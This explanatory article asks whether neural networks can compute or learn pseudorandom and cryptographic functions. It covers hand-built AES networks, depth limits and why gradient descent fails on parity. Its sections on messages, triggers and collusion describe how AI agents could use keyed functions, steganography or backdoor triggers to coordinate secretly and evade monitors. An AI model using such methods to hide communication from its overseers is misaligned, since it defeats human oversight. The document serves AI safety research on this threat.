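# Can neural networks learn pseudorandom and cryptographic functions, and what follows for hidden collusion?

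## Pseudorandomness, learning and hidden collusion explained

A pseudorandom function is quick to compute with a secret key, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Much everyday encryption relies on such functions. A neural network also computes a function, determined by a large set of numbers that training adjusts to fit data. Machine learning theorists have long asked whether training can produce a network that computes a pseudorandom function. The question now also matters for AI safety, because AI systems with that ability might exchange messages, or react to signals, that no overseer without the key could recognise.

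### Looking random to an observer with limited time

A pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) is an algorithm that stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Many PRNGs are used in simulations and games, where the output only needs to pass some statistical tests, and are not designed to resist an attacker. A cryptographic generator must produce output that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell from coin tosses.

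A pseudorandom function (PRF) extends the idea from one sequence to a family of functions, and a secret key determines which function is in use. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali gave the formal definition in 1984, but Alan Turing had described something close to it long before. His small program on a Manchester computer took a sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for numbers they had not tried. *Pseudorandom Functions*, by Bogdanov and Rosen, gives two requirements. Anyone with the key must be able to compute the output for any input efficiently, and no efficient observer without the key may be able to distinguish the function from one chosen at random from all possible functions.

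The second requirement has an exact meaning, which a game makes clear. A box contains either the keyed function F or a truly random function R. An observer D submits inputs, reads the outputs and finally says "accept" or "reject". The observer's advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

|Pr[D accepts when the box holds F] − Pr[D accepts when the box holds R]|

The function is pseudorandom if this gap is tiny for every observer whose computing effort is below some limit. An observer wins with any reliable sign that the box holds F, even without recovering the key or predicting an output.

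The limit on running time and the permitted advantage both depend on the security parameter, a number n that the designer can increase and that usually sets the key length. In theory, "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, while the advantage must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of n. In practice, designers choose a specific key length. The cipher DES, from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key, which Bogdanov and Rosen call too short for modern use. Its successor, AES, takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try.

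Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proposed a function simple enough to compute by hand. The input is a string of n bits, and the key is two secret sets of positions, S and T, each with log₂ n members. The output is the majority value of the bits at S plus the parity of the bits at T (1 if an odd number of them are 1, otherwise 0), counting 1 + 1 as 0. With n = 8, each set has three members. Suppose S is positions 1, 4 and 6, and T is positions 2, 5 and 7. On the input 10110010, the bits at S are 1, 1 and 0, so the majority is 1. The bits at T are 0, 0 and 1, so the parity is also 1, and the output is 0. Flipping bit 7 changes the output to 1, but flipping bit 3 has no effect because position 3 is in neither set.

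With eight input bits there are only 3,136 possible keys, and a laptop can check them all instantly. With n = 1,024, each set has ten members and there are about 10^47 keys, but someone who knows the key still needs to read at most twenty bits of the input. Blum and colleagues conjectured that no efficient observer who sees this function's outputs on random inputs can tell it from a random function. Bogdanov and Rosen report that, as of 2017, the best known methods for learning it took time n raised to a power that grows with log n, so the running time eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

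The conjecture covers only random inputs. An observer who can choose the inputs can flip one bit at a time and note which flips always change the output, which soon reveals most of T. Cryptographers call a function that is secure only on random inputs a weak PRF. A weak PRF is often enough for machine learning, where the learner typically works from a dataset it did not choose.

### How a network learns from examples

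A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) describes each unit as taking a weighted sum of its inputs, possibly adding a constant, and passing the result through a fixed activation function. A common activation function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A network design therefore defines an enormous family of functions, one for each setting of the weights, and training searches through that family. A PRF is similarly a family of functions, with one for each key.

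The search needs a measure of error, and a standard one is the squared loss. For an input x with correct answer y, this is half the square of the difference between y and the network's output. The average loss over all the training examples depends only on the weights. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight at once, how that average would change if the weight moved slightly. It then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average fastest, and repeats this many times. In practice, each step usually uses a small random batch of examples instead of the full set.

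Gradient descent needs a slope to follow. Livni and colleagues note that an activation function that jumps straight from 0 to 1 has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot work with it. Smoother units fix this, but the overall loss may still lack a useful slope. If changing a weight lowers the loss on half of the examples and raises it equally on the other half, the average loss barely changes, however much information the individual examples contain. Theorists such as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*) therefore model gradient descent as a learner that receives only averages over the data.

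A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all are transformers, in which each layer can combine information from many positions in the text. Producing one token takes one run through the layers, called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many calculations can be done in sequence during a pass.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

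"Can a neural network learn a PRF?" may mean any of four things, and they do not have the same answer.

A network can compute a function if suitable weights exist, even if nobody could find them. Livni and colleagues showed that if a computer can evaluate a function in T steps, a network with a number of layers proportional to T and a number of units proportional to T² can compute it. PRFs are quick to evaluate by definition, so for every key there is a network of feasible size that computes the function. A given design may still be too shallow. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no single-layer transformer computes the parity of its whole input, and constructs a four-layer transformer that does, under assumptions close to normal practice.

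In principle, surprisingly few examples are enough to determine a PRF, because each one-bit output rules out roughly half of the keys that were still possible. With 10^47 keys, a few hundred random examples are enough to single out the right key, or one that nearly always gives the same answers. Bogdanov and Rosen give the general rule that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the length of the key. An observer with unlimited time could test every key against the examples, but the observer lacks a fast method.

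No efficient method, including gradient descent, can learn a PRF from examples, because a learner that predicted its outputs could also distinguish it from a random function. Gradient descent also struggles with much simpler functions. Furman and colleagues note that networks can express parity functions but gradient descent cannot learn them efficiently. Linear algebra, by contrast, easily recovers which bits determine the parity from noise-free examples. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a related result for transformers. When the input is long enough, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely has many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, whereas flipping any bit changes the parity of the whole input.

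A model that has the key and a description of the function does not need to infer the function from examples. It can compute the output by writing out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought), or by writing a program and running it. The specification of AES, for example, is public and a few dozen pages long. Theorems about learning from examples do not apply to this case, and much of the disagreement about what models "can do" with cryptography comes from overlooking it.

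Confusing these questions leads to mistakes in both directions. A proof that training fails to learn a function does not show that no weights can compute it, and someone could in principle set such weights by hand. Similarly, a model that runs a cipher correctly with a code tool does not show that gradient descent can train a network to compute the cipher in its weights. A monitor reading the model's text and tool calls could not see that internal computation.

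### Messages, triggers and collusion

Steganography hides the existence of a message inside ordinary-looking content, whereas encryption alone makes a message unreadable without hiding that it was sent. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical setting, in which a sender and a receiver share a public channel while an auditor inspects everything on it. In the original story, two prisoners plan an escape while a warden watches. With AI systems, the warden's role is filled by a monitor, which is a model or program that reads another model's inputs, outputs or internal states to find misconduct.

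A backdoor trigger is an input pattern that makes a model behave differently than it otherwise would. Hidden collusion is coordination between AI agents that goes against the interests of those they work for and that they conceal from a monitor. Motwani and colleagues introduced the idea as "secret collusion" in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024). According to the summary in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), their formal account covers the communication channels, the monitoring, the agents' shared knowledge and what they stand to gain. Steganography is one way to collude secretly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also lists collusion through true statements that are harmless individually but whose sequence carries the signal.

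PRFs would make all of these hard to detect. In textbook encryption, the sender combines the message with the output of a PRF, bit by bit, and the result is indistinguishable from noise to anyone who lacks the key. Anwar and colleagues point out that encryption can preserve all the information in a message while making it unusable to an observer with limited computing power. A model could also use a keyed function to recognise a trigger, which tests on ordinary inputs would almost never set off. If agents used a PRF to coordinate their choices, those choices would look random. Shared knowledge can also serve as an informal key. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that language models pass covert messages more successfully when they share background knowledge that the overseer lacks.

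Three things limit what follows from this. First, random-looking characters in the middle of an email are suspicious, so the sender also has to make them pass for normal prose. Second, a hidden message is of little use unless the receiver acts on it, and a monitor can watch those actions. Anwar and colleagues base their detection method on this. Third, and most important here, the definition of a PRF applies to the colluding models as well as the monitor. If a monitor cannot learn the function from examples, neither can a model that has only examples, so colluding models would need to get the function and a shared key from somewhere else.

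### How the Alignment Project poses the problem

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, treats these matters as open research problems. Its Alignment Project is an international fund that started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications, and new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought the fund's total to £27 million. Applications are closed, and according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

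AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a page of the fund's research agenda, covers what AI systems can hide. Its premise is that models could in theory encode hidden information in their outputs, which would undermine any safety measure that relies on reading them. It calls for mathematical bounds on how much natural language can conceal and on defences such as paraphrasing, and for ways to turn a weak sign of steganography into firm evidence. Its question about backdoors is whether some natural class of functions is defendable but not efficiently learnable. A class is defendable if a defender can tell, while the model is running, whether an input is a trigger.

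The agenda also notes that strong steganographic methods usually need circuits much deeper than the calculation inside a language model. A circuit here is a network of elementary operations, and its depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another. AISI therefore considers it unclear whether a network could learn such circuits in practice, and whether gradient descent would push it to.

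These doubts are separate, and the one about depth applies only to computation inside a forward pass. A model that writes out its steps or calls a program can carry out far longer calculations, though it leaves a record that a monitor may be able to read. Hardness also doesn't always require depth. The majority-and-parity function needs only a very shallow circuit, although a complete steganographic method involves more than evaluating one such function.

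The doubt about incentives is harder to settle by theory. Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss, so a hidden channel would have to lower the loss, for example by letting the model use helpful reasoning that a monitor would otherwise penalise. AISI points to experiments in which models spontaneously developed ciphers, which is some evidence that this pressure can exist. But a cipher that only has to get past one particular monitor may be much simpler than a PRF, which has to withstand every efficient observer.

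## Whether a network can compute a cryptographic function at all

AISI's doubt about depth is the easiest of its doubts to check, because theorists have studied both the limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass and how shallow a circuit can be while still producing pseudorandom output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, cryptography does not in general need more depth than a forward pass offers. Particular designs, such as the hash function SHA-256, may still need more.

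### The limits of a forward pass

Gates are the elementary operations in a circuit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates that must work one after another. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so parallel hardware can evaluate a shallow circuit quickly.

The type of gate matters too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. A gate that tests for "at most three 1s" outputs 0 on the input 110011, because that input has four.

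The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates polynomial in the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer's forward pass can only solve problems in this class. They assume that the numbers inside the transformer have precision proportional to log n bits for a text of n tokens. This is enough for a layer to refer to any position in the text, but too little to store a long text in a single vector. Each layer therefore has to spread its work across positions in parallel, and the number of layers does not grow with the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond what is practical.

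The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without bound, so it does not rule out a transformer solving a hard problem on short inputs. It also covers only a single forward pass. A model that reads its own earlier output, as when writing a chain of thought, gains extra depth and falls outside the theorem.

In the other direction, Merrill and Sabharwal construct transformers that evaluate a constant-depth threshold circuit when the input includes a description of that circuit. So if TC⁰ contains a pseudorandom function, a transformer has enough depth to compute one.

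### Pseudorandom functions with very little depth

In 1997, Naor and Reingold showed in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions* that TC⁰ contains PRFs, provided that certain problems in number theory are hard. The key for their main function is a list of secret numbers, one for each input bit plus one extra. The input bits select which secret numbers to multiply. The function then raises a public number g to that product and outputs the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

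A toy version uses the prime 23 and g = 2, whose powers repeat every 11 steps. The extra number is 3, and the numbers for the three input bits are 4, 5 and 7. The input 101 selects 4 and 7, so the exponent is 3 × 4 × 7 = 84, which is equivalent to 7 because of the 11-step cycle. 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, so the output is 13. The input 111 also selects 5, which changes the output to 4. Anyone could break this version by trying all the keys, but a real version would use numbers hundreds of digits long.

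Naor and Reingold proved that the function is pseudorandom under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that nobody who sees g^a and g^b can efficiently tell g^(ab) from g raised to a random power. They also built a related function that is secure if factoring large numbers is hard. Once the owner of the key has computed and stored some powers in advance, the calculation is shallow because it needs only two rounds of multiplying selected numbers together. A neural network could store those powers in its weights.

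Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen (2011) describe this result in *Pseudorandom Functions and Lattices* as mainly a proof of feasibility, because the low depth requires extensive preprocessing and enormous circuits. A quantum computer could also efficiently solve the problems its security depends on. The security of their own PRFs depends on the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret vector from noisy linear equations, for which they knew of no efficient quantum attack. At least one of these PRFs is also in TC⁰. The circuits are smaller, but speed and key size were still far from those of AES.

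Much simpler candidates exist, but their security is less well proven. *Exploring Crypto Dark Matter* (Boneh, Ishai and colleagues, 2018) proposed a weak PRF (secure only on random inputs) with a depth of two. The key is a secret collection of subsets of the input positions. The first level computes the parity of the bits in each subset. The second counts the parities equal to 1 and outputs the remainder after dividing that count by 3.

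For the input 1011 and the subsets {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the parities are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The output is the number of 1s modulo 3, which is 0. Flipping the second input bit changes the parities to 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the output becomes 1. If the function output the parities themselves, an attacker could solve for the subsets with linear algebra. Taking the count modulo 3 prevents this because the result is very complicated to express in arithmetic modulo 2.

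Boneh and colleagues also proposed a depth-three function that may be secure even when the attacker chooses the inputs. They ruled out several families of attack on the depth-two function, but the security of both functions is a conjecture. *Learning with Alternating Moduli, Arora-Ge over Composite Moduli, and Weak PRFs* (Chen, Ji and Li, 2025) formalises the assumption behind such functions and proves it as hard as LWE for certain large moduli. For small moduli, it breaks some choices and gives evidence that others are secure. *Cryptanalysis of Two Alternating Moduli Weak PRFs* (Hu, Leander and colleagues, 2026) attacks several recent designs of this kind and concludes that the original security arguments need significant refinement. These attacks weaken confidence in particular designs, but the Naor–Reingold and lattice functions do not depend on those designs.

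Boneh and colleagues note that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute a strongly secure PRF, even a "weak" PRF, which only has to look random on randomly chosen inputs. This is because a known algorithm learns such circuits from random examples much faster than exponential time. Early analyses placed transformers in this class by restricting attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions, to a simplified "hard" form. Realistic attention takes weighted averages over many positions, so a transformer can do the counting that the low-depth PRFs rely on.

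Generators that weren't designed to resist an attacker can need an even smaller network. In *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, Li and Zeng (2025) construct a one-layer transformer that runs a linear congruential generator, which repeatedly multiplies a number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. Their transformer for the Mersenne Twister, a generator common in simulations, has seventeen layers and writes out intermediate steps.

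### AES and SHA-256 in figures

TC⁰ is not a useful class for analyzing AES itself, because AES works on blocks of a fixed size, and a big enough lookup table could compute any function of fixed size at a tiny depth. Even for one key, though, the table would need 2^128 entries, so what matters in practice is how deep a circuit or network of reasonable size has to be.

*'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, a public collection of circuits for cryptographic functions, lists a depth of 24 for Keccak-f, the core of the SHA-3 hash function. Keccak-f has 24 rounds with one level of AND gates in each, so the listed depths evidently count only AND gates. Including the XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, would make every circuit deeper.

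| Function | Rounds | AND gates | Depth in AND gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 6,400 | 60 |
| AES-256 | 14 | 8,832 | 84 |
| Keccak-f | 24 | 38,400 | 24 |
| SHA-256 | 64 | 22,573 | 1,607 |
| SHA-512 | 80 | 57,947 | 3,303 |

Depth is a poor measure of cryptographic strength. Keccak-f has more AND gates than SHA-256 but about one sixty-seventh of the depth. The SHA-256 circuit is probably so deep because SHA-256 repeatedly adds 32-bit numbers, and a simple circuit passes each carry from bit to bit.

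For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, has 126 layers. Leading developers generally do not publish the layer counts of their newest models. Comparing layer counts directly with the table would be misleading, because one layer of a network can do far more than one level of AND gates. For example, the only nonlinear step in AES is a lookup table called the S-box, which replaces one byte (eight bits) with another. The listed circuits need about six levels of ANDs to compute it, but a network can look up the whole table in one hidden layer.

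### AES built into a network by hand

*Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) builds AES-128 as a neural network that gives the right output for every binary input. In a talk on the paper, Shamir explains that an XOR takes two units. One outputs 1 when the first bit is larger than the second, the other outputs 1 in the opposite case, and their sum is 1 exactly when the bits differ.

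For the S-box, each unit responds to one of the 256 possible input bytes. Each output bit is 1 for half of those bytes, so the network computes it by adding up 128 units. All eight output bits take 1,024 units in a single layer. AES applies the S-box to sixteen bytes in each round, which takes 16,384 units side by side. Each layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 units for this kind of calculation, so width is no obstacle either.

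*Parameter-Resident Cryptographic Material as an Unscoped Surface for Post-Quantum Migration* (Campbell, 2026) describes a separate construction that computes all of AES-128 in 30 layers, or three per round. It matched the official test values and gave the right answer for 10,000 random pairs of plaintext and key. At three layers per round, the 64 rounds of SHA-256 would take 192 layers, more than Llama 3.1 405B has. This estimate is rough because SHA-256 uses different operations and a more efficient design might combine rounds. But it suggests that AES fits comfortably within the depth of a large language model, while SHA-256 might not fit into a single pass.

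Adding the cipher takes little extra computing time. In timings published with the code for *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the AES network processed 10,000 blocks in 11 milliseconds. Running GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019, took 539 milliseconds in the same test, so the cipher increased the total time by about 2 percent.

A network that computes a cipher correctly can still be insecure. A cipher on a digital computer receives only 0s and 1s, but a network also accepts numbers such as 0.3 or −7. Gerault and colleagues found that small changes to such inputs reveal the key, because how the output changes depends on the key bits. Their attack on full AES-128 succeeded every time and took time proportional to the length of the key. They then added a few layers that force the output to zero for ambiguous inputs, and proved that with these layers, queries with real numbers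 reveal nothing that binary queries would not.

That proof assumes exact arithmetic, which no computer has. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, recovered the first-round key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 chosen queries by exploiting floating-point rounding. The attack worked in all four number formats they tried. Adding a step that restricts inputs to the range from 0 to 1 blocks the attack, but it is not known whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision. An overseer who can feed arbitrary values into a suspected component may therefore have an advantage over one who sees only text.

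### What the benchmarks measured

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encrypted 501 texts with each of nine methods and asked models from 2024 and 2025 to recover the originals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 98 percent of the texts encrypted with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount, but none of those encrypted with the modern cipher AES. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Mistral models also recovered none of the AES texts. Scores like these can look like evidence that language models cannot compute modern cryptography at all.

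However, the models did not have the AES key. The benchmark encrypted with a random 128-bit key and showed them the ciphertext, so success would have meant breaking AES. Any person or program would be expected to score zero, and the score does not measure whether a model could carry out the steps of AES when given the key.

The failures on easier methods are more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed on the rail fence cipher, which only rearranges letters, and recovered 1 percent of the texts in the Vigenère cipher, which people broke by hand in the nineteenth century. Every model in the main comparison scored zero on RSA, even though the benchmark used the modulus 3,233, which anyone can factor with a pocket calculator. These methods are too weak for cryptographic strength to explain the failures, so weak calculation and unfamiliar formats must explain much of them. The test also capped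 each answer at 1,536 tokens, which left little room for long step-by-step work.

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, most of them from 2025, on a broader set of tasks. OpenAI's o3 answered 97.8 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the models, 234.8 out of 300, while human experts scored 267.0. In the practical challenges, models had to find and exploit flaws in encryption programs. The models could run code, because Wang and colleagues considered language models poor at arithmetic with large numbers, so these results do not measure unaided computation either.

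To test this directly, researchers could have a model encrypt a block of text with a given key, or hash a string with an older function such as MD5, without tools, and then check the answer. Neither benchmark includes that task or covers a model released in 2026. Models have improved greatly since the ones tested, so the scores are out of date even as a measure of code-breaking.

In *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) nevertheless draw a sweeping conclusion from results of this kind. They report that every tested model scored zero on modern encryption and attribute this to a "fundamental architectural constraint" that neither more data nor larger models will remove. In one argument, they cite a proof that transformers cannot compose functions over large domains and apply it to AES because AES chains many rounds and has 2^128 possible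 keys.

The hand-built networks are counterexamples to that argument as it applies to computing AES. They chain all ten rounds exactly, and they never handle a domain of 2^128 values because AES breaks its work into bytes with 256 possible values each. Mothukuri and Parizi's argument is more defensible if they mean only that language models have not broken AES, but the design of AES explains that failure without reference to the transformer architecture.

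### Building a cipher and learning one

Shamir reports that repeated attempts to train networks on pairs of AES plaintexts and ciphertexts have always failed. The networks memorise the training pairs but cannot encrypt a new plaintext correctly. He says this is because the cipher removes the simple patterns that training would otherwise pick up.

Researchers can write down suitable weights, so a lack of depth cannot explain the failure if the network is large enough. The difficulty is finding those weights from examples. Campbell, too, describes the 30-layer network as deliberately built and does not claim that training would produce anything like it.

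The origin of a model's weights therefore matters to anyone assessing whether it contains a hidden cipher. Someone who can edit the weights directly could insert a cipher without any training. If the model has only been through ordinary training, a hidden cipher in its forward pass is plausible only if gradient descent could have found one.

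## Why training on examples fails on parity

Theorists often use parity to study what gradient descent can learn, because the function is simple enough to analyse exactly. The secret key is the set of positions whose bits count towards the parity. Linear algebra recovers this set easily, but gradient descent fails when the set is large. It fails on much stronger functions for the same reason.

### Recovering the key with linear algebra

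In a four-bit input, each position has an unknown s, which is 1 if the position belongs to the secret set and 0 otherwise. Each example gives one equation in these unknowns, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Suppose the inputs 1100, 0110, 0011 and 0111 all have the label 1. The inputs 0110 and 0111 differ only in the last bit and have the same label, so s₄ = 0. The input 0011 then gives s₃ = 1, 0110 gives s₂ = 0, and 1100 gives s₁ = 1. The secret set is therefore positions 1 and 3.

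Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, does the same for any number of bits n, using about n examples and n³ elementary operations. A few random examples will follow from the others, but with n + 10 examples the chance of failing to find the set is below one in a thousand. For a parity on 100 bits, that means 110 examples and about a million operations, which a laptop finishes almost instantly.

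The examples therefore contain all the necessary information, and any failure must come from the way training uses them. The method needs clean labels, because the equations contradict each other if some labels are wrong. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that, with such labels, no known algorithm finds a secret set of k positions in time n raised to a power that grows more slowly than k.

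### Why the gradient says almost nothing about the key

The argument is easier if each bit is written as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. The parity of positions 1, 2 and 3 is then the product x₁x₂x₃. Multiplying it by the parity of positions 1, 2 and 4 cancels the shared factors and leaves x₃x₄, which is +1 when the two parities agree and −1 when they differ. Over all inputs, x₃x₄ takes each value equally often, so the two parities agree on exactly half of them. The same holds for any two different parities, so a guess with two of the three positions right scores no better than chance, just like a guess with none right.

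Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed what this does to gradient descent. Write h for the correct label, p for the network's output, and g for the rate at which the output changes when one particular weight moves. With the squared loss, the slope for that weight on a single example is (p − h) × g. The average slope over all inputs is therefore

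average of (p × g) − average of (h × g)

The first average does not involve the target, so it is the same whichever parity is correct. All the information about the key is in the second average, which measures the correlation between the parity and g.

Now consider all N parities that could be the target. Because they are uncorrelated, they behave like N arrows of length 1 at right angles to each other. The function g behaves like another arrow, whose squared length is the average of g². By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of an arrow along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length. So

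sum over all N parities of (average of (h × g))² ≤ average of g²

For a target picked at random, the mean square of the part that depends on the target is therefore at most the average of g², divided by N. Summing over all the weights gives the same bound for the whole gradient, so the part that depends on the target is typically at most 1/√N times the size of the output's gradient on a single example.

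This ratio is the signal available to gradient descent. The bound holds for any architecture and any fixed setting of the weights, so it also applies to deeper or wider networks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved it for the squared loss and for common classification losses.

| Secret set | Possible parities (N) | Largest typical signal | Batch size at which sampling noise is equally large |
|---|---|---|---|
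| 3 of 50 bits | 19,600 | 1/140 | 19,600 |
| 10 of 100 bits | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1 in 4 million | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| Any subset of 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The last column matters because training estimates the average slope from a batch of random examples, with an error of roughly one over the square root of the batch size. A batch of about 20,000 examples is routine and large enough to detect the signal for 3 of 50 bits, but nobody can collect 10³⁰ examples.

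Rounding can also erase some of the signal, because the computer adds the small informative part to a much larger part that does not depend on the key. In 32-bit arithmetic, each result can be off by about 1 part in 17 million, so a signal of 1 in 4 million is only about four times the rounding error, and a signal of 2⁻⁵⁰ would disappear entirely. In 64-bit arithmetic, a signal of 2⁻⁵⁰ is eight times the rounding error. More precise arithmetic would fix the rounding problem but would not reduce the sampling noise.

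The same calculation applies to the majority-and-parity function of Blum and colleagues. With 1,024 input bits and ten positions in the parity, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible parities. Even if the network already had the majority half of the key, the signal about the parity half would be at most about 1 part in 580 billion.

Training fails on parity because the loss surface is almost flat in the directions that lead to the best solution, not because the network gets stuck at a poor one. Furman and colleagues study a model that combines its inputs in pairs up a binary tree. They prove that its loss for parity has no spurious local minima, which are low points that trap training before it reaches the best solution. Parity is still hard to learn in that model.

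### From a single step to a whole training run

Training might still succeed when each step gives only a weak signal, because information could accumulate over many steps. The statistical query model, which Kearns introduced in 1998, addresses this possibility for a learner that receives only averages. The learner picks any function of the input and label with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data, with an error of at most a tolerance τ. A gradient with a small error is a set of such averages.

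*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same Pythagorean argument to show that a query can have a correlation larger than the tolerance τ with at most 1/τ² possible parities. For all the others, the same answer is within the permitted error, so it does not distinguish between them. For parities of 3 out of 50 bits and a tolerance of 0.1, one query can rule out at most 100 of the 19,600 candidates, so the learner may need about 196 queries. For parities of an arbitrary subset of 100 bits, it may need about 10¹⁸ queries even with a tolerance of one in a million.

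A learner that finds a parity of k out of n bits using T queries of tolerance τ must have T/τ² at least proportional to nᵏ. For parities of unrestricted size, Kearns proved that the learner needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which uses individual examples that the statistical query model does not provide.

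Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out two gaps between Kearns's theorem and real training. The proof allows the errors in the answers to be as unhelpful as possible, but errors from random batches are random. The theorem also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, which leaves open whether a particular parity is hard.

Abbe and Sandon's *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual random inputs, so a small average signal is strong evidence of failure but not a proof. They also showed that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities if the network and its starting weights are chosen carefully enough.

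An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018), covers more ordinary training. It defines the cross-predictability of a family of functions. To compute it, one draws two functions at random from the family, averages their product over all inputs, and squares the result. The cross-predictability is the average of this square over many draws. For k-bit parities, the two functions are identical with probability 1/N and otherwise uncorrelated, so the cross-predictability is 1/N.

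They proved that if this number shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n, gradient descent with a little random noise cannot learn the family in a feasible number of steps. The same holds for stochastic gradient descent with limited memory per example. Parities meet the condition as long as k grows with n, however slowly. The noise can be exponentially small, and Gaussian elimination would still work if the labels had noise of that size, so the result does not depend on corrupting the data.

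Abbe and Sandon also explain why the same methods do so well on photographs, which contain intermediate clues that parity lacks. Whether a picture contains a certain object is correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left corner is sky blue. A network with random weights probably already computes something slightly correlated with that colour, which training can build on.

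In one experiment, researchers trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images of 169 squares, each black or white at random, to tell whether the number of black squares was odd. The network learned the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gaussian elimination could have solved the problem with the same images, since it needs only slightly more than 169 of them.

That experiment used the parity of all the squares, a single known function with no secret set, so counting candidates does not directly explain why it is hard. Shoshani and Shamir proved that fixed parities are hard to learn in a simple case, where a network with one hidden layer and random starting weights is trained by gradient descent with random noise on a loss that measures correlation. The number of steps needed to make real progress grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity,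 even though a network with one more hidden unit than there are bits could compute it exactly. The constants in the theorem are large, so with ordinary settings it covers only parities over several hundred bits or more.

The choice of architecture matters much more for a fixed function like this one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all its input bits. Such a network reads its input one step at a time and can update a running parity as it goes. Depth is less useful in fully connected networks. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove in *On the non-universality of deep learning* that, under noisy gradient descent, two layers are as powerful as any greater number for doing better than chance on functions of bits.

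### Small parities and sudden success

Ordinary training does work when the secret set is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, using fresh random examples at every step. They tried 15 combinations of network type and size, three kinds of starting weights, three loss functions and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. With the best of four learning rates, every combination reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its 25 runs. Transformers also succeeded but needed batches of at least 16.

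In most of these runs, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. The time to success grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, close to the statistical query limit.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that the network finds the answer by random search. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples finished at similar times. Making the network much wider would amount to running many random searches in parallel, but it did not bring a matching speed-up.

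The slope for the weight on input xᵢ depends on the average of the label times xᵢ times a function of the unit's weighted sum. If position i is in the secret set, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels one factor and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. A typical unit correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so training pushes the weights on the secret positions slightly harder.

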